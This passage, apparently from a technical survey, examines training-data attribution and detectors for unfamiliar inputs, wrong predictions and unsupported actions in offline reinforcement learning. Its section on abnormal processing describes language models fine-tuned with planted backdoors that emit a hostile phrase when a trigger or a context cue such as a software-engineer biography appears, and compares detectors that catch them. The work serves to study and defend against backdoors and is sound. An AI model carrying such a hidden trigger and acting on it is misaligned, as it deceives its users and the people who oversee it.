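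In the search for unsafe examples, the cosine between gradients also beat the plain gradient product in all six combinations of model and setting. This fits the earlier argument that gradient lengths distort a trace. For choosing training data for a later test, similarity again did slightly better than gradient cosines, but most of the differences were about as large as the variation between random selections.

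Both benchmarks test whether a method can find known cases, but they provide little evidence about whether two methods explain an ordinary decision the same way. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measured this for 12 methods, using seven language models, five tasks and 1,000 training documents for each combination. It grouped the methods by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model or shared words. Methods within a group often agreed, though less on full rankings than on which documents resemble each other. The rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated, and this pattern was stable across models.

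They also tested whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method predicts which document another method ranks higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 0.65 only for pairings of shared words with text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods may agree on which of two documents ranks higher even when their full rankings differ, which would explain why the methods perform similarly on benchmarks.

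The calculation gives little reason to distinguish between the two. The prediction multiplies a single score difference by a weight fitted separately for each test case, so it can only reproduce the other method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy should therefore be about $(1+|\tau|)/2$, and an accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.3 or −0.3. If two methods agree on half the test cases and rank documents in opposite orders on the rest, accuracy can be high while the average correlation is near zero. Plain gradients and influence functions showed this combination, which an auditor would not consider agreement.

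Low agreement does not show which method is wrong, or whether any is, and methods that agree could share a mistake. When Schoenegger and Roth inspected individual examples, they found that matches based on shared words often came from repeated prompt templates. Gradients and representations sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, which have little in common except that neither solves the user's task.

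### Comparing a trace with a known rule

Yan and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the correct relevance of every case is known. They based it on case-based decision theory, which values an action by adding up its returns in past cases, weighted by how similar each case is to the present one. They placed 20 hidden cases in a two-dimensional space, gave each a return for three actions, and made similarity fall with distance along a bell curve. The weighted sums determined the returns for 500 training inputs and 200 test inputs. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, to predict these returns. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and compared traces on 96 test inputs per seed.

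The network never saw the 20 hidden cases, so no trace could name them. The reference instead gives each of the 500 training cases the score

$$\chi_i(x) = e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2}\,\big[r_i(a)-r_i(b)\big],$$

where $a$ is the best action under the rule and $b$ the second best. A training case scores highly if it is close to the query and had a much better return for $a$ than for $b$.

Yan and colleagues compared this reference with their case decomposition, which multiplies the coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ from the linear fit by the same difference in returns. They also tested versions of three influence methods on the same fit. The overlap in the table is the number of cases in both top-30 lists divided by the number in either.

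| Trace | Correlation with the reference | Overlap of the top 30 | Same sign in the trace's top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case decomposition | 0.600 | 0.390 | 83% |
| Influence function | −0.023 | 0.124 | 50% |
| Representer points | 0.026 | 0.043 | 40% |
| Gradient product | −0.026 | 0.043 | 61% |

An overlap of 0.390 means that about 17 of the 30 leading cases matched. About 7 matched for influence functions, and about 2 would match for a random list.

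The reference scores a case by how close it is to the query and how clearly it favours one action, not by the effect of removing it, so these results do not refute influence functions. Influence depends on the fit's error on a case, so a case that the fit predicts exactly has zero influence, even if the reference scores it highly. For example, a past patient who resembles the present one and responded just as the model predicts is a good precedent, even though removing her record would have little effect on the model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of score measure different things. The reference is closer to what an auditor checking support wants to know.

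The reference also favours case decomposition because both contain the factor $r_i(a)-r_i(b)$. Suppose a tenth of the cases have a relevance of 1 and the rest 0, and the return differences average zero and are unrelated to relevance. A trace that listed only the return differences would then correlate with the reference at $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, without measuring relevance. Because of the shared factor, and because the reference's weights are always positive, the signs compared in the last column match exactly when $\alpha_i(x)$ is positive. The 83 per cent agreement therefore means that 17 per cent of the leading coefficients were negative.

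Case decomposition did not pass a removal test. Yan and colleagues deleted the ten cases that most supported each decision and refitted the linear model. The normalised margin fell by 0.0019, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0044 to 0.0082, and they could not distinguish this drop from the effect of deleting ten random cases. With 500 training cases and only 16 features, the remaining cases can easily make up for the ten deleted ones, so the result is compatible with strong support.

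They also tested how much the trace depends on what the network has learned. For each query, they took a vote on the best action among the 30 cases with the largest coefficients, weighted by coefficient size. In the trained network, the vote matched the rule's choice 94.5 per cent of the time, and the fitted action values correlated with the true ones at 0.996. In a network with random weights, the vote was still right 88.5 per cent of the time, but the correlation was only 0.059. Random weights probably keep nearby inputs close together, and nearby inputs usually have the same best action. Precedents that agree with a decision are therefore poor evidence that the network has learned how much support each action has.

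The leading cases were also less stable than the decisions. After 500 passes through the training data, the fitted values explained 98.1 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, but the overlap between the top 30 cases and the final top 30 was only 0.539. When Yan and colleagues added noise to the recorded returns at 40 per cent of their standard deviation, the fit still gave the same action as the network 94.5 per cent of the time, but the overlap with the original leading cases fell to 0.505. Hospital outcomes depend a lot on chance, so a trace could rank different patients at the top even when the recommendation stays the same.

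In a second experiment, the network chose between a low, medium and high bid in an electricity market. The inputs came from real records of electricity demand, but Yan and colleagues constructed the prices and returns. They compared the network with an explicit rule that averages the returns of the 50 most similar training cases, with more weight on the closest. The two chose the same bid for 95.9 per cent of inputs, but their scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.112. Agreement on which bid is best therefore doesn't show that the network scores the other bids as similar cases would.

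One of their worked examples shows that reading only the strongest cases in a trace can mislead. The network chose the low bid, and the fit favoured it over the medium bid by 7.99. The three strongest supporting and three strongest opposing cases together contributed −0.70, which points towards the medium bid. The thousands of remaining cases contributed 8.70 and decided the result.

None of these experiments tested an unsupported action. Yan and colleagues gave every case a return for every action, including in two other tasks based on records of income and credit-card debt, so a gap like the one at drug B could not occur. They also did not isolate unfamiliar inputs. They came closest in the bidding task, where they trained on the first 292 days of 2017 and tested on the last 73. Demand may have differed in those final weeks, but the training data included winter days from the start of the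 year.

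## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

An auditor needs a score to pick out which of a system's many decisions she should distrust, because even an accurate trace doesn't identify them. Researchers have tested such scores on new kinds of input, such as the six-year-old in a hospital that treats only adults; on wrong predictions, which can occur for any patient; and on inputs that look ordinary but trigger an abnormal process inside the network, such as a backdoor. A detector that finds one of these may miss another. Only the new kinds of input are chosen because the training data doesn't support them, so the other tests provide less direct evidence about support.

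### Early detectors based on influence

In 2019, Schulam and Saria tested resampling uncertainty estimation, which estimates how much a prediction would vary with a different sample of training cases. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on each of eight regression data sets, including house prices, concrete strength and yacht hydrodynamics. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded a tolerance, which they varied from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all errors. For most data sets and tolerances, their score detected wrong predictions better than a density estimate, the Laplace approximation, and a less computationally demanding version of the score that took a single gradient step instead of using the Hessian. On data from a power plant, no method's AUROC reached 0.56.

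The density estimate measured distances between raw inputs, so the experiment does not show how influence compares with distances in a network's representation. The test cases also came from the same data sets as the training cases, so few would have been unfamiliar. The comparison with the Laplace approximation is more useful because the two scores differ mainly in whether they include the model's errors on similar training cases. Including those errors seems to help find wrong predictions.

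Schulam and Saria also used their score to predict a range of likely outcomes for each case. On all eight data sets, these predictions assigned a lower likelihood to the actual outcomes than deep ensembles did, which combine several separately trained networks. Schulam and Saria took the ensembles' results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the ensembles.

In 2020, Alaa and van der Schaar tested how well the width of the discriminative jackknife's intervals identified the largest tenth of errors on four regression data sets. Its AUPRC was between 0.77 and 0.88, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing. It tied with deep ensembles for the highest score on the yacht data. On house prices and energy efficiency, three other methods scored higher, including Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units switched off.

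These scores are hard to compare because the competing methods train their own networks. On the yacht data, the mean squared error ranged from 22 for one method to 328 for another, so the detectors were tested on errors in very different predictions. The test also did not include a softmax score or a representation distance.

An artificial example in the same paper comes closer to testing support. Alaa and van der Schaar trained a network to predict $y = x^3$ plus noise from inputs concentrated around zero. When the influence calculation included its second-order correction, the jackknife's intervals widened towards the extremes, where training cases were scarce. Without the correction, the intervals were equally wide everywhere, which fits the earlier argument that deleting one case usually changes a prediction very little.

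Madras, Atwood and D'Amour designed another method from this period, local ensembles, specifically to detect extrapolation. It measures how much of a prediction's gradient lies in directions in weight space that barely affect the training loss. If the prediction changes along those directions, many networks fit the training data about equally well but disagree about that input. Leverage applies a similar idea to directions in the representation instead of the weights.

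GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li introduced in 2021, uses a gradient but no training cases. It computes the loss between the network's output probabilities $p$ and a uniform distribution $u$, then adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries in the last layer. By the same chain rule as for influence, that gradient is $(p-u)\,\phi(x)^\top$, so the score is

$$\lVert p-u\rVert_1\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_1.$$

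The first factor measures confidence. With two classes, it is 0.8 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.2 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. The second factor is the total size of the activations. An auditor can calculate both from one forward pass without computing gradients. Igoe and colleagues argued in 2022 that the success of such detectors does not show that gradients are necessary. GradNorm is therefore better understood as a combination of a confidence score and a representation score than as a form of influence.

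### New kinds of input

Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution, which is their measure of correlation with trusted cases, with distances and confidence scores on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images. The networks were trained to classify small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The benchmark's "near" images show new classes that resemble the known ones, and its "far" images, such as house numbers or textures, are more obviously different. The table gives the AUROC for separating these unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

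| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, all inputs together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
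| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

Keenan and colleagues describe the version that scores one input at a time as competitive, but not better than the best baselines. That is fair, though nearest neighbours did better in all four columns and softmax confidence did better in three. Some of the gaps are small, and Keenan and colleagues do not report how much the results would vary between training runs. Even so, the results provide no evidence that influence detects new kinds of input better than a simple distance does.

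The version that processes all the inputs together had the highest scores on the far images. Unlike the other detectors, it compares the test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted cases, so unfamiliar inputs that resemble each other can form their own group. An auditor could use this version on a month of stored decisions, but not for a patient who needs a decision now. It would also have less information to use if the log contained only one child, because there would be no group to find.

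Distances have a clearer advantage on larger photographs in some networks. Karmacharya and colleagues tested their sparse-feature cosine on two networks trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the convolutional network ResNet-50. They compared it with seven other detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the average AUROC over all eight sets and the result on SSB-Hard, a set of new classes that closely resemble the known ones. ViM, one of the other detectors, combines energy with the part of the representation that lies outside its main directions.

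| Detector | Transformer, average | Transformer, SSB-Hard | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-feature cosine | 0.924 | 0.726 | 0.896 | 0.643 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.707 | 0.893 | 0.652 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.469 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.872 | 0.564 |
| Energy | 0.708 | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.721 |
| Largest logit | 0.753 | 0.642 | 0.872 | 0.725 |

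On the transformer, the representation-based detectors averaged much higher than the two that use only logits. On ResNet-50, the averages were close, except for that of the Mahalanobis distance, and the logit-only detectors did best on the most difficult images. The Mahalanobis distance was among the better detectors on the transformer but slightly worse than chance on those images. An auditor therefore needs to test a detector on the network she is examining rather than rely on its reputation.

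The averages also depend on which image sets the researchers include. Three of the eight sets are handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and COVID images, which look nothing like ordinary photographs. Without them, the sparse-feature cosine averages 0.840 on ResNet-50 and the largest logit 0.843, so the cosine's lead on that network comes entirely from these three sets. On the transformer, the cosine still leads the next best detector, but by a smaller margin, 0.889 to 0.875.

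The best detector, the sparse-feature cosine on the transformer, still misses many unfamiliar inputs. When Karmacharya and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, it also accepted 26 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average, and 84 per cent on SSB-Hard. If a hospital's unfamiliar patients differ from its familiar ones as subtly as the SSB-Hard classes differ from the familiar classes, the detector would miss most of them.

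Part of the method's advantage comes from using several layers. Adding earlier layers improved the nearest-neighbour distance even more, though it made another distance-based detector worse in some cases. Textures were easier to detect in earlier layers, while another set of new classes was easiest to detect in the last. The experiments included neither an influence method nor plain softmax confidence, so the comparison on small photographs remains the only direct comparison with influence for new kinds of input.

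### Wrong predictions

A detector that recognises new kinds of input can be useless for finding errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 detectors on five main networks trained on ImageNet. They used 77 sets of images: one for each of 15 types of corruption at five strengths, one of photographs that networks often misclassify, and one of artistic renditions of familiar objects. Within each set, the detector had to separate the network's errors from its correct predictions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks, the first of which is a vision transformer.

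| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Softmax confidence detected errors better than any distance used on its own in these three networks. Trust Score, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, came second. On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, so the network's errors tended to lie closer to the training data than its correct predictions. Karmacharya and colleagues found an average of 0.894 for this distance on the same architecture when the task was to detect new kinds of input, though the two papers may have used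 different trained weights.

The normalised Mahalanobis distance from Müller and Hein's 2025 paper did not solve the problem. It scored 0.456 on the transformer and did slightly worse than the original distance on ConvNeXt-B.

Shin and Kim give two reasons why distances perform poorly. A distance in the full representation mostly measures the features that separate the classes, and the network has already used those features to calculate its confidence. A distance to the whole training set can also mislead because a misclassified input is often typical of the data in general but unusual for the predicted class.

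They tested the first explanation by combining distances with softmax confidence. On its own, distance to the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than distance to the whole training set. After they combined each with softmax confidence, the difference fell to about 0.2 points, which suggests that confidence already contained most of the information added by comparing with the predicted class.

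Confidence still leaves out some information because it is a single number. In a representation with 768 features, a very small change along any of 767 independent directions does not affect it. CANARY, Shin and Kim's own detector, detects unusual values in the part of the representation that varies least. It removes the 512 main directions of variation, then measures the distance to the 100th nearest training case that the network correctly assigned to the same class. It combines this distance with softmax confidence, using labelled validation images to set the weights. The weight on softmax confidence was between 70 and 95 per cent.

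The improvement was small, with average AUROC rising by about 0.001 on ViT-B/16, 0.005 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and image set, and in the other six its AUROC was lower by at most 0.0002. This is strong evidence that CANARY rarely does worse than softmax confidence, but the 385 combinations are not independent tests, because 375 of them use corrupted versions of the same validation images.

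CANARY helps most where softmax confidence is weak. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same transformer whose different fine-tuning affected how well softmax confidence ranked their errors. CANARY's average gain was 0.0042 for the version where confidence ranked errors less well and 0.0008 for the other. Because both versions have the same architecture, differences between architectures are less likely to explain the pattern.

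Other detectors did better than softmax confidence in some tests. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on the distance to the network's decision boundaries reached 0.801 for one network, compared with 0.792 for softmax and 0.796 for CANARY. But on ImageNet the same detector scored up to 0.066 lower than softmax. Shin and Kim also tested a combination of softmax confidence and the size of the activations, which GradNorm also uses. It did worse than softmax alone on ViT-B/16 (0.836 against 0.854) but slightly better on a network trained without labels (0.855 against 0.852).

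CANARY finds nothing unusual in errors that look completely typical of the wrong class, a limit that Shin and Kim acknowledge. It also finds nothing unusual about the 84-year-old woman if the network represents her like a much younger patient.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, also found that confidence worked better than distance, in a much narrower experiment. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one random seed, and it misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Softmax confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.923. Distance to the average representation of the predicted class reached 0.822, and a combination of softmax confidence, distance and entropy (how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes) reached 0.881.

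The difference matters in practice because a system may accept the decisions rated most reliable and send the rest to a person. The 5,000 images that softmax confidence ranked as most reliable included 8 errors, compared with 48 for the distance and 34 for the three-signal combination. Gogulapati also used labelled images to choose thresholds that guarantee, with high statistical confidence, an error rate below 5 per cent among accepted cases. With 250 labelled images, softmax confidence met this requirement while accepting 71 per cent of the test images, but no threshold on the distance or the combination met it. With 1,000 labelled images, softmax confidence accepted 85 per cent, the combination 81 per cent and the distance 62 per cent.

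Adding a distance helped Shin and Kim but lowered the AUROC here. Giving the distance no weight would have kept the AUROC at about 0.924, the score of softmax and entropy combined, so the loss must come from how the method weighted the three signals. Gogulapati used logistic regression, which fits the probability of an error instead of directly improving the ranking, and fitted it to only 76 errors. CANARY chooses its weight by how well the combined score ranks errors, and can use softmax confidence alone when the distance adds nothing.

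The distance in this experiment was also very simple and ignored correlations between features. Gogulapati does not claim that better distances would fail too. Resampling the test images gave a range of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss from adding the distance to the other two signals, but this range does not account for variation between training runs. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs. The results agree with Shin and Kim's much broader tests, which makes it plausible that confidence is the better default for finding classification errors.

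The influence methods from 2019 and 2020 were also used to look for errors, but in small regression networks with no softmax output. Neither Shin and Kim nor Gogulapati included an influence score. We therefore do not know whether influence would find errors that softmax confidence misses in a modern classifier.

Even success at finding errors would not show that a method can detect a lack of support, because a good error detector should flag the 70-year-old men in the earlier example even though they have a thousand precedents in the training data.

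### Ordinary-looking inputs with abnormal processing

Influence tracing has succeeded most clearly with backdoors. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer most prompts normally but reply with a fixed hostile phrase when a trigger was present. In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt. In the context-dependent version, each prompt contained a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply if the person was a software engineer. These biographies look ordinary, and the model has to infer the person's job before the backdoor activates.

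They compared functional attribution with two versions of the Mahalanobis distance and two other detectors that use the model's activations. One, TED, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The other trains an autoencoder on normal activations and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly. All detectors had the same 313 trusted texts and 4,096 further clean texts. The table gives the AUROC, and the numbers in the first column are how many examples each model had seen during fine-tuning.

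| Model and backdoor | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple, 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2B, simple, 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Llama 8B, simple, 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2B, context-dependent, 16,384 | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |

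On the context-dependent backdoor, functional attribution was nearly perfect, while both Mahalanobis distances were only slightly better than chance. Functional attribution led TED, the strongest competitor, by 0.22, about half its lead over the Mahalanobis distances. On simple backdoors that the model had learned well, the best activation-based detector came within 0.03 of functional attribution. The advantage of functional attribution was therefore largest when the trigger depended on meaning or when the model had only begun to learn the backdoor.

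A model can also learn representations that hide anomalies. On one such model, the two Mahalanobis distances scored 0.660 and 0.853, while functional attribution scored 1.000. But nobody had trained that model to evade an influence score, so the result does not show that influence scores would still detect anomalies in a model trained to evade them.

A weakness in these tests affects all the scores in the table. Keenan and colleagues evaluated only triggered prompts that produced the hostile phrase and clean prompts that did not, so searching the responses for that phrase would have had an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's response, so some of its success may come from the unusual response rather than the process that produced it.

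Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the normal and abnormal cases have the same possible outputs. A language model plays one of two characters and judges whether sums are true or false. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob believes that the first digit of every answer should be one higher. When the trusted cases came only from Alice, functional attribution separated Bob's cases with an AUROC of 1. This result used the version that processes all inputs together, and Keenan and colleagues did not report results for distances. The character's name appears in every prompt, so a distance might also have separated the two characters.

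They also tested 25 combinations of attack and data set on image classifiers, using a defence rating that rises when a method reduces the attack's success and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. For example, a defence that lowers the attack's success rate from 95 to 5 per cent and clean accuracy by 3 points scores $(0.90 - 0.03 + 1)/2$, or 0.935. Among the versions of functional attribution that score one image at a time, the best averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven existing defences.

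Those existing defences target backdoors specifically, and none is a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, so the image results do not show how influence compares with either distance. Functional attribution's advantage was also much smaller when attackers had altered only 0.1 per cent of the training images. It averaged 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59, neither far above the score for doing nothing. In one of the 25 combinations, two of the three versions scored exactly 0.5.

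Functional attribution also detected adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to mislead a classifier. Its AUROC ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 across four types of attack. This test again used the version that processes all test inputs together. Without results for other detectors, it is hard to tell whether influence was necessary to detect these images.

Together, the language-model experiments are good evidence that influence can detect backdoored decisions, especially when the trigger depends on context. However, the method's inventors ran these experiments, using backdoors they planted themselves. The poisoned training cases support the backdoored decisions, so these results do not show that the score would detect a decision that no training cases support.

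### Access, tuning and computing time

Functional attribution needs trusted cases that the network is known to process normally, and correct outputs alone do not establish this. In one of Keenan and colleagues' backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, the version that compares inputs with each class separately had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, and increasing the set beyond 250 images added little.

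The quality of the trusted set matters more than its size. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The version that averages over all trusted cases fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect. An auditor who draws trusted cases from the log she suspects could therefore weaken the detector without noticing.

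The comparisons also assume full access. An outside auditor who can see only output probabilities can use only confidence scores, even for targets where another family of methods does better.

Some methods also benefited from choices that an auditor could not make in advance. In the tests on image backdoors, Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest rating. This treats the detectors equally but requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. They also reported three versions of their own score. Averaging over all trusted cases worked best on traffic signs, and comparing by class worked best on CIFAR-10.

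For new kinds of input, they changed both what the score measures and the sampler's settings. In one backdoor test, the results were stable over a wide range of settings, but that does not show that a single version would work on all three targets. CANARY, by contrast, used the same number of neighbours for every network and nearly always removed the same number of directions. Shin and Kim tuned only its combination weight, using ordinary validation images.

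In most comparisons, the methods differ much more in computing time than in AUROC. CANARY adds about 50 millionths of a second to the time the network takes to make each prediction. Functional attribution took 12 seconds per text on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B. At those rates, 10,000 decisions would take 33 hours on one processor for Gemma and 72 hours for Llama, compared with 17 minutes for the activation-based detectors on Gemma.

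These times are averages over several hundred texts that share the same sampled weights. Checking a single decision on its own would take more computation or storage per text, because an auditor would still have to generate or store all 1,000 sets of weights. On an image classifier, 250 sets worked almost as well as 2,000 and would cut the time per image to about 15 thousandths of a second. Keenan and colleagues did not report whether the same reduction works for language models.

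The older influence methods are limited instead by the computation and memory they need. The discriminative jackknife's computation is proportional to the number of training cases multiplied by the number of weights, which Alaa and van der Schaar say restricts it to relatively small networks. Resampling uncertainty estimation in its basic form stores and inverts the full Hessian. Schulam and Saria suggest approximations that would avoid this but did not test them, so the results from networks with 50 or 100 hidden units may not carry over to the systems that auditors now examine.

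## Studies of unsupported actions in logged data and robot control

Most of the networks in those detection experiments learned from labelled examples. Untried actions are a bigger problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from logged data alone and cannot try other actions.

### How choosing the highest estimate selects errors

Many offline systems estimate each action's value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterward. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, even if no recorded outcome has corrected that estimate.

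Suppose drugs A, B and C have true recovery rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 in a group of patients, and doctors gave the group A and C but never B. The log of treatments is large enough to make the estimates for A and C exact. The estimate for B comes from other kinds of patients and is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so it is right on average.

| Estimate for untried drug B | Drug chosen | Estimated recovery rate | True recovery rate |
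|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Always giving drug A would have achieved 0.70. The errors for drug B average zero, but only an overestimate affects the choice. More untried drugs make this worse. With ten drugs like B and independent errors, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is estimated at 0.8.

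When treatment takes several steps, the error also spreads to the estimates for logged actions. A common training method sets the target for a recorded step to $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. For example, an earlier treatment that was recorded thousands of times might earn no reward and lead to the situation above. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the estimate for drug B is 0.8, the target for the earlier treatment is 0.79 instead of 0.69. An auditor who checks only whether the earlier treatment was common would miss the error, because the treatment's estimated value depends on a later action that nobody took.

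*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual remedies into methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy and methods that lower the value estimates of actions outside the data. The results of both depend on how well the method identifies those actions.

### Measuring the support of an action

The most direct measure is the action's probability under an estimate of the behaviour policy. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the auditor has to fit a probability density, often a bell curve for each situation. Wang and colleagues object that a bell curve has only one peak. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle (−1) and half steered right (+1). A bell curve fitted to these records has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at −1 and +1, so driving straight into the obstacle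 looks better supported than steering left or right.

Measuring the distance to the nearest logged action avoids this mistake. The auditor looks up similar situations and finds the recorded action closest to the chosen one. In this example, the distance is 0 for steering left or right and 1 for driving straight ahead. She still has to decide which situations count as similar, and a single mistaken record can make an action look supported. Using a more distant neighbor, such as the tenth nearest action, would reduce that risk.

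Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from data. They add noise to logged actions and train the network $D$ to recover the originals from the noisy action and the situation. To test a new action, they add noise to it as well and measure how far the network's reconstruction is from the action they started with:

$$E(s,a) = \lVert a - D(a+\sigma\epsilon,\,\sigma,\,s)\rVert.$$

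Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. In the steering example, the best possible network returns $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ for a noisy action $y$, which is close to −1 or +1 unless $y$ is near 0. With $\sigma=0.5$, the average error is about 0.07 for steering left or right and 0.74 for driving straight ahead. A single test can be misleading, because if the noise happens to be almost zero, the network returns nearly 0 for an action of 0 and the error is also close to 0. Wang and colleagues argue that using several randomly chosen noise levels makes the score more robust.

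They count an action as unsupported if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on logged actions. At the 95th percentile, the rule would also flag 5 per cent of the logged actions. In their experiments, lower thresholds suited logs with a narrow range of behaviour, and higher ones more varied logs.

The scores are easiest to inspect in the navigation task, which has only a position and a step size. The diffusion model's reconstruction error separated supported from unsupported combinations across the whole range. Ensembles of prediction networks often failed to flag unsupported combinations, and Monte Carlo dropout was also unreliable at identifying them. A variational autoencoder, an older type of reconstruction model, came closer to the diffusion model's results but is less able to represent several distinct behaviours. The diffusion model also performed better than the autoencoder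 on data from simulated robots. These tests did not include influence scores or distances between representations.

Wang and colleagues then separate unsupported actions that might help from those likely to do harm. Another network, trained on the log, predicts the situation that would follow each unsupported action. They call the action beneficial if that situation resembles the logged ones and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the situation predicted after the best supported action. All other unsupported actions count as detrimental. During training, the method lowers the values of detrimental actions and gives beneficial ones a bonus.

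This classification relies on extrapolation too. The hospital's log shows the effects of drug B only in younger patients. If a network trained on that log predicts that a woman of 84 would recover as they did, the predicted situation resembles ones in the log and has a high value, so the method classifies drug B as beneficial. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the accuracy of these predictions. Their definition also compares only the situations that follow an action, so an action that causes severe immediate harm could still be classified as beneficial. An auditor should therefore still report a "beneficial" action as unsupported.

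The separation improved the learned policies slightly. On nine data sets of simulated robot movement, where an expert scores 100, the full method averaged 93.2, compared with 91.6 when all unsupported actions were penalised equally and 93.0 for an earlier method, A2PR. These scores measure how well the robots moved, not how many unsupported actions the detector found, so a policy could score well even if the detector missed many unsupported actions, as long as the missed ones were harmless.

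### How often value estimates lead away from the actor

Offline systems often train two networks, an actor that gives each action a probability and a critic that estimates each action's value. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to adapt a trained actor to a new goal without retraining it. They measured how often different decision rules chose an action to which the actor gave a very low probability.

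| Decision rule | Actor's probability below 0.001 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained actor | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Highest value estimate | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Actor combined with a model of the new goal | 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Actor combined with value estimates | 4.8% | 15.4% | 34.8% |

The combined rules multiply $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$ by $\rho(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}$ and rescale the products into probabilities, where $\pi_\theta$ is the actor, $\rho$ is the other model, and $\alpha$ sets the actor's weight. If an action has zero probability under the actor, the product is zero, so the action also has zero probability under the combined rule.

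Hossain and colleagues call these percentages support-violation rates, but they judge support by the actor's own probabilities, not by the log. An actor that samples from these probabilities will rarely choose a low-probability action. With 20 possible actions, it would choose those with probabilities below 0.001 less than 2 per cent of the time, whatever data it had learned from. The hospital's network recommended drug B for the 84-year-old patient with a probability of 0.7, so this measure would count the drug as supported.

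The actor can also be too narrow. If it puts nearly all its probability on one action, every other action may fall below 0.001, including some that appear in the log. The figure of 99.9 per cent therefore shows that the actor was very unlikely to take almost any of the actions the critic rated highest. Finding out how many of those actions lacked precedents would require counting comparable records.

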